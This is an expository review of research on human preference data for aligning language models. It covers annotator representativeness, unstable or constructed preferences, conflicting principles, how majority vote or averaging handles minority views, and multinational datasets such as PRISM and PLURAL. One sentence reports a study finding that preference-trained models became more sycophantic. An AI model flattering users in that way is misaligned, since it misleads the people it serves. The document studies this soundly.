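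Later tests make these comparisons less certain. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), put questions from a US census survey to many models and found that the order and lettering of the options strongly affected the answers. Whatever their training, models tended to seem closest to the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread across the options. A base model that resembles low-income Americans in such a test may just be answering almost at random. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models expressed different political views when they wrote freely than when they had to pick an option.

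Even a real shift after training could not be attributed to the annotators alone. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour depends on its pretraining data and training method as well as the labels. The labels themselves depend on the instructions. The contractors were told to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the researchers suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. The prompts came mostly from customers OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list, which began with its own employees and so favoured people in the company's networks. To isolate the annotators' influence, an experimenter would have to change only the annotators and keep the model, prompts and instructions fixed.

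### Three roles for an annotator

Whether annotators should be representative depends on why a developer consults them. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, in which case the designers should follow their decision because of whom they represent, even if the designers think it is wrong.

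| Role | Who should label | How to check the labels | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' labels | Mostly as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Measure agreement between annotators | Mostly as noise |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Avoid tests that reward agreement | Record the share holding each view |
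| Authority | A random or representative sample | Avoid tests that reward agreement | Use a fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

Annotators in the first role don't need to be representative. If a company wants its assistant to sound cheerful, it needs annotators who recognise the tone it has in mind. Coyne accepts this for style, since the company owns the product and its reputation is at stake. He recommends that annotators provide evidence about facts when the question is the dose of a medicine, and evidence about a community when the question is whether a word is offensive. He recommends giving them authority over whether an assistant should take sides in a political controversy, because the public has a claim to decide.

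Evidence about harm may require diversity more than proportional representation. A group that makes up 2% of the population would supply two annotators in a proportional pool of 100, too few to show reliably which outputs its members find harmful. A developer looking for these harms should recruit more annotators from such groups, as DIVE did by filling thirty groups.

Coyne assigns InstructGPT to the first role because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. This reading is selective, since the same passage lists the labellers' preferences before the researchers' and adds those of the customers who wrote the prompts. But the screening test does fit the first role. Coyne assigns Anthropic's assistant to the second role because its researchers let workers use their own intuitions and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". If that assignment is right,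 a crowd in which 20 people do most of the work is weak evidence about a community.

The third role is incompatible with the first, because a company can't treat annotators as the public's representatives while dismissing those who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns that a company that calls its annotators representatives but keeps control may seem to pass responsibility for harmful outputs to them when the company is still responsible. To give annotators authority, the company has to accept their decision as well as recruit a representative sample. Someone also has to settle which population they represent, which is difficult for a product used in nearly every country.

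### When numbers make up for weak judgement

The usual argument that many ordinary annotators can be better than a few experts is Condorcet's jury theorem, the basis of the partial defence of Delphi. If annotators judge independently and each is right slightly more often than not, the majority of a large enough group will almost always be right. For example, if each is right 55% of the time, a majority vote of 11 annotators is right 63% of the time, a vote of 101 is right 84% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 is right almost always.

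Shared instructions can break the independence condition. Suppose a guideline misleads annotators on a fifth of the questions and helps them on the rest. Each annotator is right 40% of the time on the questions where it misleads them and 65% of the time on the others, which averages to 60%. A very large panel gets nearly all of the first set wrong and nearly all of the others right, so adding people never raises its accuracy much above 80%.

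The theorem also requires that there is a correct answer. When annotators supply evidence about a community, the correct answer is whatever most of its members think, and a random member gives that answer more often than not by definition. Random selection therefore satisfies the conditions even if no annotator has special insight, but a pool chosen in another way may not. If most contractors disagree with most users, adding contractors makes a wrong majority verdict more likely, as it does when annotators share a prejudice. The theorem doesn't apply to the third role, because the annotators' standing there doesn't depend on being right.

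### Preferences that may not exist

All three roles assume that an annotator's choice expresses a judgement. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that it often doesn't. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people's answers to the same political questions, asked at different times, were only weakly related.

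They sort annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but must click something. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task, such as confusing instructions, and a genuine preference is one the annotator really holds. Treating a label as noisy assumes that the annotator has a considered view that the label failed to record. An annotator who gives a non-attitude has no such view, so averaging more of these answers won't uncover one.

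Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests. A developer can show annotators the same item again on another day, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order of the options, or ask about several items that involve the same value. Answers that change between sessions suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. None of these tests detects an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer means "informative". To detect that, the developer needs interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

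The researchers applied the first test to PRISM, a collection of ratings from many countries. They found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, but this doesn't show how common non-attitudes are, because all 44 were selected for inconsistency. PRISM also shows raters several replies together, and the same greeting may deserve a different score beside a better or worse one.

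To test the effect of rewording, they used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Three pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens across an example set. Choosing the better of two answers may also be easier than rating one prompt on a scale, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for answers that clearly differ in quality.

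Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators with below-average inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that the inconsistency is not random noise. But the scale may explain part of this link. If someone rates every dangerous prompt between 90 and 100, those ratings can't differ by 15 points, while the ratings of someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Filtering by this measure could therefore remove lenient people along with careless ones, much as OpenAI's screening could remove careful people who disagreed with its researchers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

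### Discretion when principles conflict

Even an annotator with stable views has to choose when two good principles favour different answers. For example, an assistant could give a user who feels tired and can't concentrate an accurate list of possible illnesses, advice to see a doctor, or reassurance. Choosing one answer puts one principle above another, and the label doesn't record which. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion" and compares it with a judge's discretion.

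They measured it in two public collections of preference data, including the harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's crowdworkers. They took 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful", from a project that had asked the public for rules for chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which of two answers each principle favoured, if either. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours an answer and none opposes it, in conflict if they favour different answers, and indifferent if none favours either.

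Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, and no principle prevailed every time. In these conflicts, Anthropic's workers most often sided with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least often with the principles of being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. This fits their task of identifying harm.

The workers' labels went against the principles in 28.9% of the cases where the principles were in consensus. In the other collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was between 14% and 20%, depending on whether annotators had judged helpfulness, safety or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, which is too strong, because the annotators had never seen the 21 principles and may have applied a sensible one that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle required. Its own choices went against the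 consensus less than 1% of the time, as one would expect when the same model also judged what the principles required.

The study also compared the workers' priorities with those of trained models. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data ranked 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the workers. Two language models then trained with reward models ranked 71% and 44% of the pairs differently from the workers, about the same as the 69% and 39% before that training. The researchers measured this by asking the models to choose between two given answers, so the answers the models write themselves may have changed more. Even if a reward model reproduces its annotators' priorities fairly well, the assistant trained with it may not share them.

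## One model trained on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tried to isolate the annotators' influence by training the same models separately on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They also varied how they combined the ratings, which allows a rough comparison of the effects of who rates and what a developer does with the ratings.

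### The raters and the answers

The researchers recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 563 lived in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. Participants used a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to judge whether an answer was toxic, showed emotional awareness, was sensitive and open, contained gender stereotypes, and was helpful. If the within-person correlation is 0.05, as assumed for the notice board, the 5,475 ratings of toxicity carry about as much information as 4,560 independent ones. The reduction is small because each person rated only five answers.

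All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a model without safety filtering. For some answers, the researchers told it to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed 85% of the time. Participants who called an answer emotionally aware also called it toxic about a fifth of the time.

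### How the groups' ratings differed

The table shows how belonging to a group changed the odds of a higher rating, holding the other recorded traits constant. The last column converts the odds into percentages, assuming that 40% of the comparison group agree with the statement.

| Group | Compared with | Statement | Change in odds | Would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | × 0.82 | 35% |
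| Men | Women | Stereotyped | × 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | × 1.28 | 46% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | × 1.27 | 46% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive | × 1.58 | 51% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | × 1.44 | 49% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | × 0.59 | 28% |

Ali and colleagues describe the first row as men rating the answers "18% less toxic", but the 18% is a difference in odds. In this example, the share who agree differs by only about 5 percentage points. The estimates are also imprecise. The published p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.72 to 0.93 for men and toxicity, 1.06 to 1.53 for conservatives and emotional awareness, and 1.16 to 1.78 for Black participants and emotional awareness.

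The researchers tested 70 differences, and these seven were significant. Three or four would probably have been significant by chance even if no groups differed. The result for conservatives and emotional awareness is the weakest. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

### What survived training

Ali and colleagues trained seven freely available "uncensored" models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They mostly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, to make the better-rated answer more likely relative to the worse-rated one. For one comparison they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes the answers that score above the average for that prompt more likely.

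GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers. It rated toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as absent (0) or present (1). The table gives the average differences across the seven models, with approximate intervals again calculated from the p-values. Both groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings.

| Model trained on ratings by | Compared with | Quality scored | Difference | 95% interval |
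|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.057 to −0.013 |
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.012 to 0.086 |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.019 to 0.073 |

A difference of 0.049 means about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. The choice of group affected only the quality that the group had rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's.

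Two groups can rate answers differently and still produce the same model. If Black participants rated every answer one step higher than White participants did, the better answer in each pair would not change, so DPO would train the same model on both sets of ratings. The differences in the table must therefore come from something other than uniform leniency, such as the groups ranking answers differently, or from chance. A group that gives most answers high marks also leaves fewer pairs with a clear winner, and the resulting weaker training could explain part of the gap between models.

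Training a model on a group's views may not bring it closer to that group. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models towards the German population improved their fit to demographic subgroups in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons and worsened it in 49.7%. Within Germany, the fit improved in only 18 of 48 comparisons.

Chance is hard to rule out in Ali and colleagues' experiment. The intervals reflect variation between the seven models, all trained on ratings from the same people, so they don't show how much the result would change with different participants. The study included only 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Training models on two random halves of the same group would show how much models differ when their raters differ only by chance, but the researchers report no such test.

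On a general-knowledge test, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 61.4% of questions correctly after training on White participants' ratings of emotional awareness and 58.8% after training on Black participants' ratings. These ratings have no obvious bearing on knowledge of science or history, so training on small sets may produce differences of a few points by chance.

### How majority vote removes a minority

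Suppose ten people rate two answers for toxicity from 1 to 5. The answers are the same except that one contains a joke about women drivers. Seven raters don't mind the joke, and three find it very offensive.

| Answer | Seven raters | Three raters | Majority vote | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the joke | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Without the joke | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

After a majority vote, the two answers have the same label, so DPO doesn't learn to prefer either. If the same three people object to such jokes in a thousand other answers, the vote removes their objection every time. With averaging, the answer without the joke still scores better, even after the averages are rounded to 3 and 2, as Ali and colleagues did. Rounding can erase a smaller minority's objection, though. If only one rater in ten objected, the average of 2.3 would round to 2.

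The average also depends on how strongly people express themselves. Suppose the seven raters slightly preferred the answer with the joke, giving it 1 and the other answer 2, while the three gave them 5 and 1. The unrounded averages would be 2.2 and 1.7, so the minority would get its way because its ratings are further apart. That may be right if the joke really hurts them, but it also gives more influence to anyone who exaggerates.

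Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement in the toxicity ratings. The middle column gives the approximate number of labels each one leaves, and the last column shows how much lower average toxicity was than in the untrained models.

| Method | Labels | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
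| One rater's rating for each answer | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, but it used three times as many labels. Comparing averaging with majority vote is fairer because both leave one label per answer. Averaging still did 45% better. Requiring unanimity discarded about 85% of the answers, so its poor result may be mostly sampling error.

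Majority vote did hardly better than using one person's rating. With three raters and five possible ratings, all three can easily give different ratings, and the researchers broke such ties at random. A vote on a yes/no question would have fewer ties and might do better.

The result is a good reason to average graded ratings instead of voting on them. Ali and colleagues go further and suggest that disagreement among annotators may be "an essential safety signal". But they measured average toxicity and did not test whether the trained models avoided the remarks that a minority objected to. Averaging could have worked better only because it keeps more information than voting does about how toxic each answer is.

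### Who rates against how the ratings are used

The researchers also converted the five-point ratings to three-point and two-point scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so having less data may explain part of its smaller reduction. The converted ratings might also differ from those people would give if they saw only two options.

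To compare training methods, Ali and colleagues combined the ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. This is weak evidence against GRPO in general. GRPO needs a score for every new answer the model writes, but participants had rated only the original answers, and the paper doesn't explain how the new ones were scored.

| Comparison | Difference in toxicity |
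|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or two-point | 0.044 |
| Every rating or majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |
| Every rating or unanimous answers only | 0.203 |

The paper's claim that technical choices have stronger effects than which group rated the answers holds better for toxicity than for emotional awareness. For toxicity, every technical choice in the table mattered more than whether women or men rated the answers. For emotional awareness, the gap between DPO and GRPO was 0.055, about the same as the gaps between liberals and conservatives (0.049) and between White and Black participants (0.046).

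An average score can also hide the effect of changing the raters. If a model trained on women's ratings avoided one kind of insult and a model trained on men's ratings avoided another, the two models could have equal toxicity scores and still offend different people.

The model's behavior also depends on which qualities the developer asks people to rate. Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, much more than training on ratings of both toxicity and emotional awareness. It also raised emotional awareness by 0.068, which was not significantly different from the 0.083 gained by training on emotional awareness ratings.

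### When several answers are acceptable

A developer who asks annotators only for the best answer doesn't learn whether the others were acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues studied this problem in Malaysia in *Hidden Consensus* (2026). Their example is the date of the country's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963, so either date can be a reasonable answer.

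Twenty Malaysians judged model-written answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept any number of the answers. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the judges. On a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted a practical answer about business, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and the way companies communicate. A format that allowed only one winner would discard the second answer.

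Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support, which is close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore shows that people found most of the answers good enough, but not that they shared particular cultural perspectives. Their written reasons are better evidence of shared perspectives, although Chua and colleagues present only a few examples.

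The researchers also say that picking one winner per prompt distorts which answers seem popular. Answers in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although each position had majority support on 73 to 80 prompts. The top answers were tied on 44 prompts, so A's lead may depend partly on how the ties were broken.

Chua and colleagues did not train a model. A reward model need not favour one answer, because it gives equal scores to two answers that win equally often. The format still matters for learning a norm, because if an annotator finds two answers acceptable but has to choose one, DPO makes the rejected answer less likely relative to the chosen one, just as it would if the rejected answer broke a rule. A developer could avoid this by asking annotators which answers are acceptable before asking which is best.

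### Who judges the trained models

Every result about the trained models in Ali and colleagues' study depends on GPT-4o-mini's scores. Two human experts checked 50 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o-mini averaged 85%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points because the sample was so small. If GPT-4o-mini's scores consistently favoured one group's idea of emotional awareness, scoring more answers would not remove that bias. The models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by less than five points, so a small bias could produce the difference. Black participants might judge the model trained on their ratings to be more emotionally aware than the other.

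Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity most, and they conclude that inclusive approaches improve safety. But a developer can't use GPT-4o-mini's scores to decide whose ratings to include, because leaving out men, conservatives and Black people could also improve those scores.

Telling the scoring model to take a group's point of view is not a reliable solution. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), giving instruction-tuned models a demographic profile moved their judgements closer to those of White people and men, but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. This worsening occurred mainly in judgements of offensiveness.

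Differences in style could also affect the scores. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models trained on people's preferences wrote longer answers, were more sycophantic and did more to build a relationship with the user. GPT-4o-mini might mark a longer, warmer answer as emotionally aware whichever group supplied the training ratings.

The choice of models and participants limits the results further. Two of the seven models scored no better than guessing on the general-knowledge test. All seven began without safeguards, so training could reduce their toxicity more than it could a commercial assistant's. The participants had chosen to work on Prolific, and only 46 were over 60. To get a large enough conservative group, the researchers merged "conservative" with "rather conservative", which gave 208 people from two countries with different politics.

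*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares model judges with each population of human annotators separately, which can show whether a judge fits one population better than another. A more direct test of Ali and colleagues' models would be to have women, men, liberals, conservatives, and Black and White people compare the models' answers without knowing whose ratings each model was trained on.

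## Preference data gathered across many countries

Ali and colleagues' raters came from two countries, but a chat assistant may have users in nearly every country. Other researchers have tried to recruit annotators who more closely resemble those users. One result is PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found that people gave different scores to identical exchanges. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built it with 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, whom they recruited through Prolific in late 2023 (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024).

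Participants first answered a survey about their background and how they wanted an AI system to behave. Nearly 1,400 of them then held conversations with language models, usually about six each. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something that reflected the participant's values, and two had to be about a subject that divides people in their community or country. Up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation.

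Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good reply, because they wanted people's own views. They also linked each rating to the rater's survey answers, so a developer can see how the model ranking changes with the raters. For example, one Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and one model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. But random samples of 100 participants also produced very different rankings, so some of these regional shifts may be chance.

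### Who picks the model, and who has to use it

A developer who collects feedback from some people and releases the model to everybody needs to know how well it will serve those who gave no feedback. The ideal experiment would train a separate model on each group's feedback. Kirk and colleagues approximated this by simulating panels that chose among the 21 existing models. For the panels, they used participants from the United States whom they had roughly matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender.

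1. The program draws a panel at random. It has 10, 20, 50 or 100 people of all kinds, or else 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.
2. The panel picks the model with the highest average rating among its members.
3. Everybody gets that model. The program looks up how highly the whole sample had rated it, and how highly non-male, non-white and younger participants had.
4. Repeating this many times gives a range of outcomes for each kind of panel.

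Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less, as expected when ten participants supply only about ten ratings per model. Restricting the panel to one group generally made people outside that group less satisfied. For instance, panels of 100 men did worse for the whole population than mixed panels of the same size.

White panels were an exception. The models they picked pleased the population as a whole slightly more than those picked by mixed panels, but left non-white people worse off. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose white people make up 75% of the population and rate model A at 70 and model B at 68, while everyone else rates A at 55 and B at 60. The population's average rating is then 66.25 for A and 66 for B. A mixed panel sees almost no difference and often picks B by chance, while a white panel sees a two-point gap and picks A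 more reliably. Choosing A instead of B raises the overall average by a quarter of a point but lowers the minority's rating by five points. A developer who checks only the overall average would conclude that the white panel was better.

No panel could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model won only 45% of the times it appeared among the four opening replies, though this was clearly better than the 25% expected from picking at random.

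The results were similar for British participants, and when the researchers counted choices instead of averaging scores. But these results are only a rough guide to what training on different groups' feedback would do. The matched American sample had 230 people, too few to be representative in anything but the matched traits. A panel of 100 would also include about a third of the people whose satisfaction was used to judge it, which makes large panels look better than they are. Because participants chose their own subjects, a panel of men may also have picked a model that was good at the subjects men raised, rather than one whose values they shared.

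### Whom PRISM leaves out

Prolific could supply census-matched samples only for the United States and Britain, and needed at least 300 people for each. These two countries therefore account for 42% of PRISM's participants. Another 129 participants came from Australia and New Zealand. Asia outside the Middle East has more than half of the world's people but supplied only 60 participants.

Reweighting could restore the proportions, but if those 60 people counted for 55% of the total, each would have a weight of nearly 14, and the effective sample size would fall from 1,500 to about 190. They would also still be English-speaking internet users who had signed up for paid research. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is disproportionately white, Western and educated, and that crowdworkers' incentives may differ from other people's.

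### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM's survey also invited participants to write a few sentences on how an AI system should always behave. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted all 1,500 statements by the values they expressed. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and no other value appeared in more than 23%.

These percentages measure what came to mind, which can differ from what people care about. When asked directly, most of the same participants strongly agreed that factual answers were important. The content of their statements is better evidence of disagreement than the percentages are. Some people who asked for truth wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of a question, and some wanted facts that others find offensive. Participants also disagreed about a human-like manner, which 131 liked and 76 disliked, and about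 restrictions on harmful content, which 106 wanted and 38 opposed, often as censorship.

Many participants attached conditions, such as avoiding abusive language unless the user requests it. A choice between two answers can't record such a condition. A developer can know that users want accurate answers and still be unable to build a model that reliably gives them, so Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale go too far when they treat models' continuing factual errors as a sign that current methods fail to identify what people want. The counts are approximate, since agreement between two people who coded the same sample of statements had a kappa of only 0.49.

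### When the answer someone wants is not on offer

A person who wants religious comfort can't express that preference by choosing among four secular answers, though they could state it in writing. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, investigated this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. One was a language model's default answer. The researchers prepared the other three, two expressing opposite values and one balanced.

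They focused on two contrasts that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One is between secular and traditional values, and the other is between self-expression, which stresses personal autonomy, and survival, which stresses economic and physical security. In all five countries, many people were close to the middle, but a substantial number held each combination of values.

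The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. To measure the overlap between people and models, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score of any model on each contrast. Only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

The comparison exaggerates how much more people vary than models. Each person's score on a contrast is based on about seven choices, and each model's on about three times as many, so chance spreads the people's scores more widely. But chance does not explain why all the models lean the same way, which matters more for anyone collecting preference data. When a model wrote four independent answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. In the other 85% of sets, somebody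 who prefers traditional answers would have to choose for some other reason, such as length or tone, and the data would not show their preference.

### Contrasting answers on purpose

Zhang and colleagues widened the range of values in a single model's answers by telling it to write four answers "that represent diverse values", so that each answer could depend on the ones before it. The share of answer sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. Making a model's word choice more random did not reliably widen the range.

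To test whether this helps training, the researchers prepared three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's opening prompts: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and contrasting answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o then played an annotator with one consistent preference, such as always choosing the more traditional answer. They trained models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare the trained models with the untrained versions.

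After training on either set of independent answers, the models expressed the preferred value more strongly than the original models in only about half of the comparisons, no better than chance. After training on contrasting answers, they did so in roughly 70 to 90%. One model told to vary its answers was therefore more useful than 21 models answering independently. The experiment shows that the preference was almost impossible to learn from PRISM's original answers, even when the annotator applied it consistently. It doesn't show that religious or conservative users would be happier with the trained models, because GPT-4o both chose the answers and judged the results.

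A developer needs examples on which people disagree, as well as a representative pool of annotators. Without such examples, the labels will look much the same whoever provides them. Before paying anyone, a developer can check for them by counting how often the sets of candidate answers include the positions known to divide the users.

Zhang and colleagues used the contrasting method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement about a single case. But these annotators came from a data-labelling platform, not the representative survey, and only a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Asking for "diverse values" also doesn't specify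 which values to include, so the selection depends on the model, and 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer.

### Training towards a national profile

Social scientists already have representative samples from far more countries than any labelling project has. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turn such survey answers into preference data in *PLURAL*. The survey answers come from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They selected 100 people from each of 20 of these countries, matched to the national mix of sex, age and education, and kept only the questions about how people ought to live or act.

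A language model received a participant's background and answers and wrote a realistic request for advice and two replies, one that fitted the participant's views and one that didn't. If someone had put family above leisure, for example, the request might concern a conflict between the two. This produced about 500,000 pairs of replies. None of the 2,000 participants saw the pairs, so the model inferred their preferences from what they had told an interviewer.

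Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries and tested it against GLOBE, an older study that scored societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy. Another model scored the answers to 900 dilemmas on GLOBE's seven-point scales. Training reduced the average distance between the model's scores and the country's GLOBE scores by 15.7% for Japan, 27.7% for India, and amounts in between for the other three countries. Telling the model which country the user came from, without this training, reduced the distance by 1.4 to 6.3%, a reduction that was not statistically significant.

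The researchers also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. The table shows how often they chose the answer from the model trained on PLURAL.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untrained model | 72% | 58% | 71% |
| A model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | – |

Neither result for Brazil was clearly different from chance. The figures probably overstate the difference users would notice, because the researchers picked the 36 prompts where the two models' automatic scores differed most.

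The five trained models also differed from one another much less than the five countries do, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a change that brought the model closer to all five countries at once. A harder test would be whether the model trained for India fits India better than the model trained for Japan does.

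### Does a national average represent anyone?

If half of a country scores 2 on one of these seven-point scales and the other half scores 6, a model that scores 4 has no error by this measure, even though it matches no one in the country. Community Alignment's survey suggests that this problem is real, since it found people with sharply different values within each of its five countries. GLOBE's figures have a further limitation, because they come from middle managers and so aren't national averages.

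*Measuring the Machine* (2026) defends national profiles by arguing that some patterns characterise whole populations, even in countries as divided as the United States. It cites criteria from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, one of which is that a profile must hold for a majority of the population. An average may not meet that condition. A profile that does is useful as a description, for instance to warn a visitor that most people in a country would find a gesture rude. It is a weaker guide to answering a particular citizen, who may belong to the minority.

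Agarwal and colleagues recognise the danger of stereotyping and leave open how a developer should use their data. The data also preserve views that many developers would refuse to teach. If a participant said that men have a stronger right to jobs than women, the preferred replies are those that agree. Training hardly changed the models' scores on GLOBE's measure of gender equality, perhaps because earlier safety training made them resistant to the change. The survey can't settle whether that resistance is a mismatch error or a protection for women in the country concerned, so a developer has to decide.

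PLURAL links each pair to the individual behind it, so a developer does not have to average across people. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares models' answers with the full spread of survey answers in a country. A model that gave only the midpoint of a divided country's answers would fail this test. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) looks at individuals, using questionnaires that measured the relative importance each of 959 Americans gave to 19 values.

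### Turning choices back into rules

None of these collections includes a written statement of its norm, so a user who wanted to object to the norm would have to read thousands of pairs and guess what the preferred answers have in common. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-step method that automates this guessing. The method reverses Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, by recovering principles from choices people have already made.

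1. A language model looks at each pair and the recorded choice, and proposes rules that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups rules that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one rule from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each rule to all the pairs, noting which answer the rule favours or that the rule is irrelevant.
5. The program drops rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or do more harm than good, then ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong.

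Suppose the data contain 100 choices and four candidate rules reach the last step.

| Prefer the answer that ... | Relevant | Right | Wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names its sources | 40 | 30 | 10 | kept (+20) |
| is shorter | 90 | 50 | 40 | kept (+10) |
| offers religious comfort | 20 | 6 | 14 | dropped (−8) |
| warns about mixing medicines | 4 | 4 | 0 | dropped (too rare) |

The finished list would leave out religion, even though people who care a great deal about it may have made six of the choices. It would also leave out the medicine rule, even though that rule was never wrong. The list summarizes the most common reasons for choosing an answer, so it is a poor source of minority norms or rare dangers.

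Researchers can measure how much of the original data the rules capture by having a language model use them to predict unseen choices. Findeis and colleagues tried this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. GPT-4o predicted the majority's choices about as well with the rules as without them, but this reveals little because its default choices already matched most of the majority's. So the researchers reversed every label and extracted new rules from 65 of the reversed choices. GPT-4o predicted 66% of unseen reversed choices correctly with these rules and 27% without them. On a larger sample, the figures were 61% and 34%.

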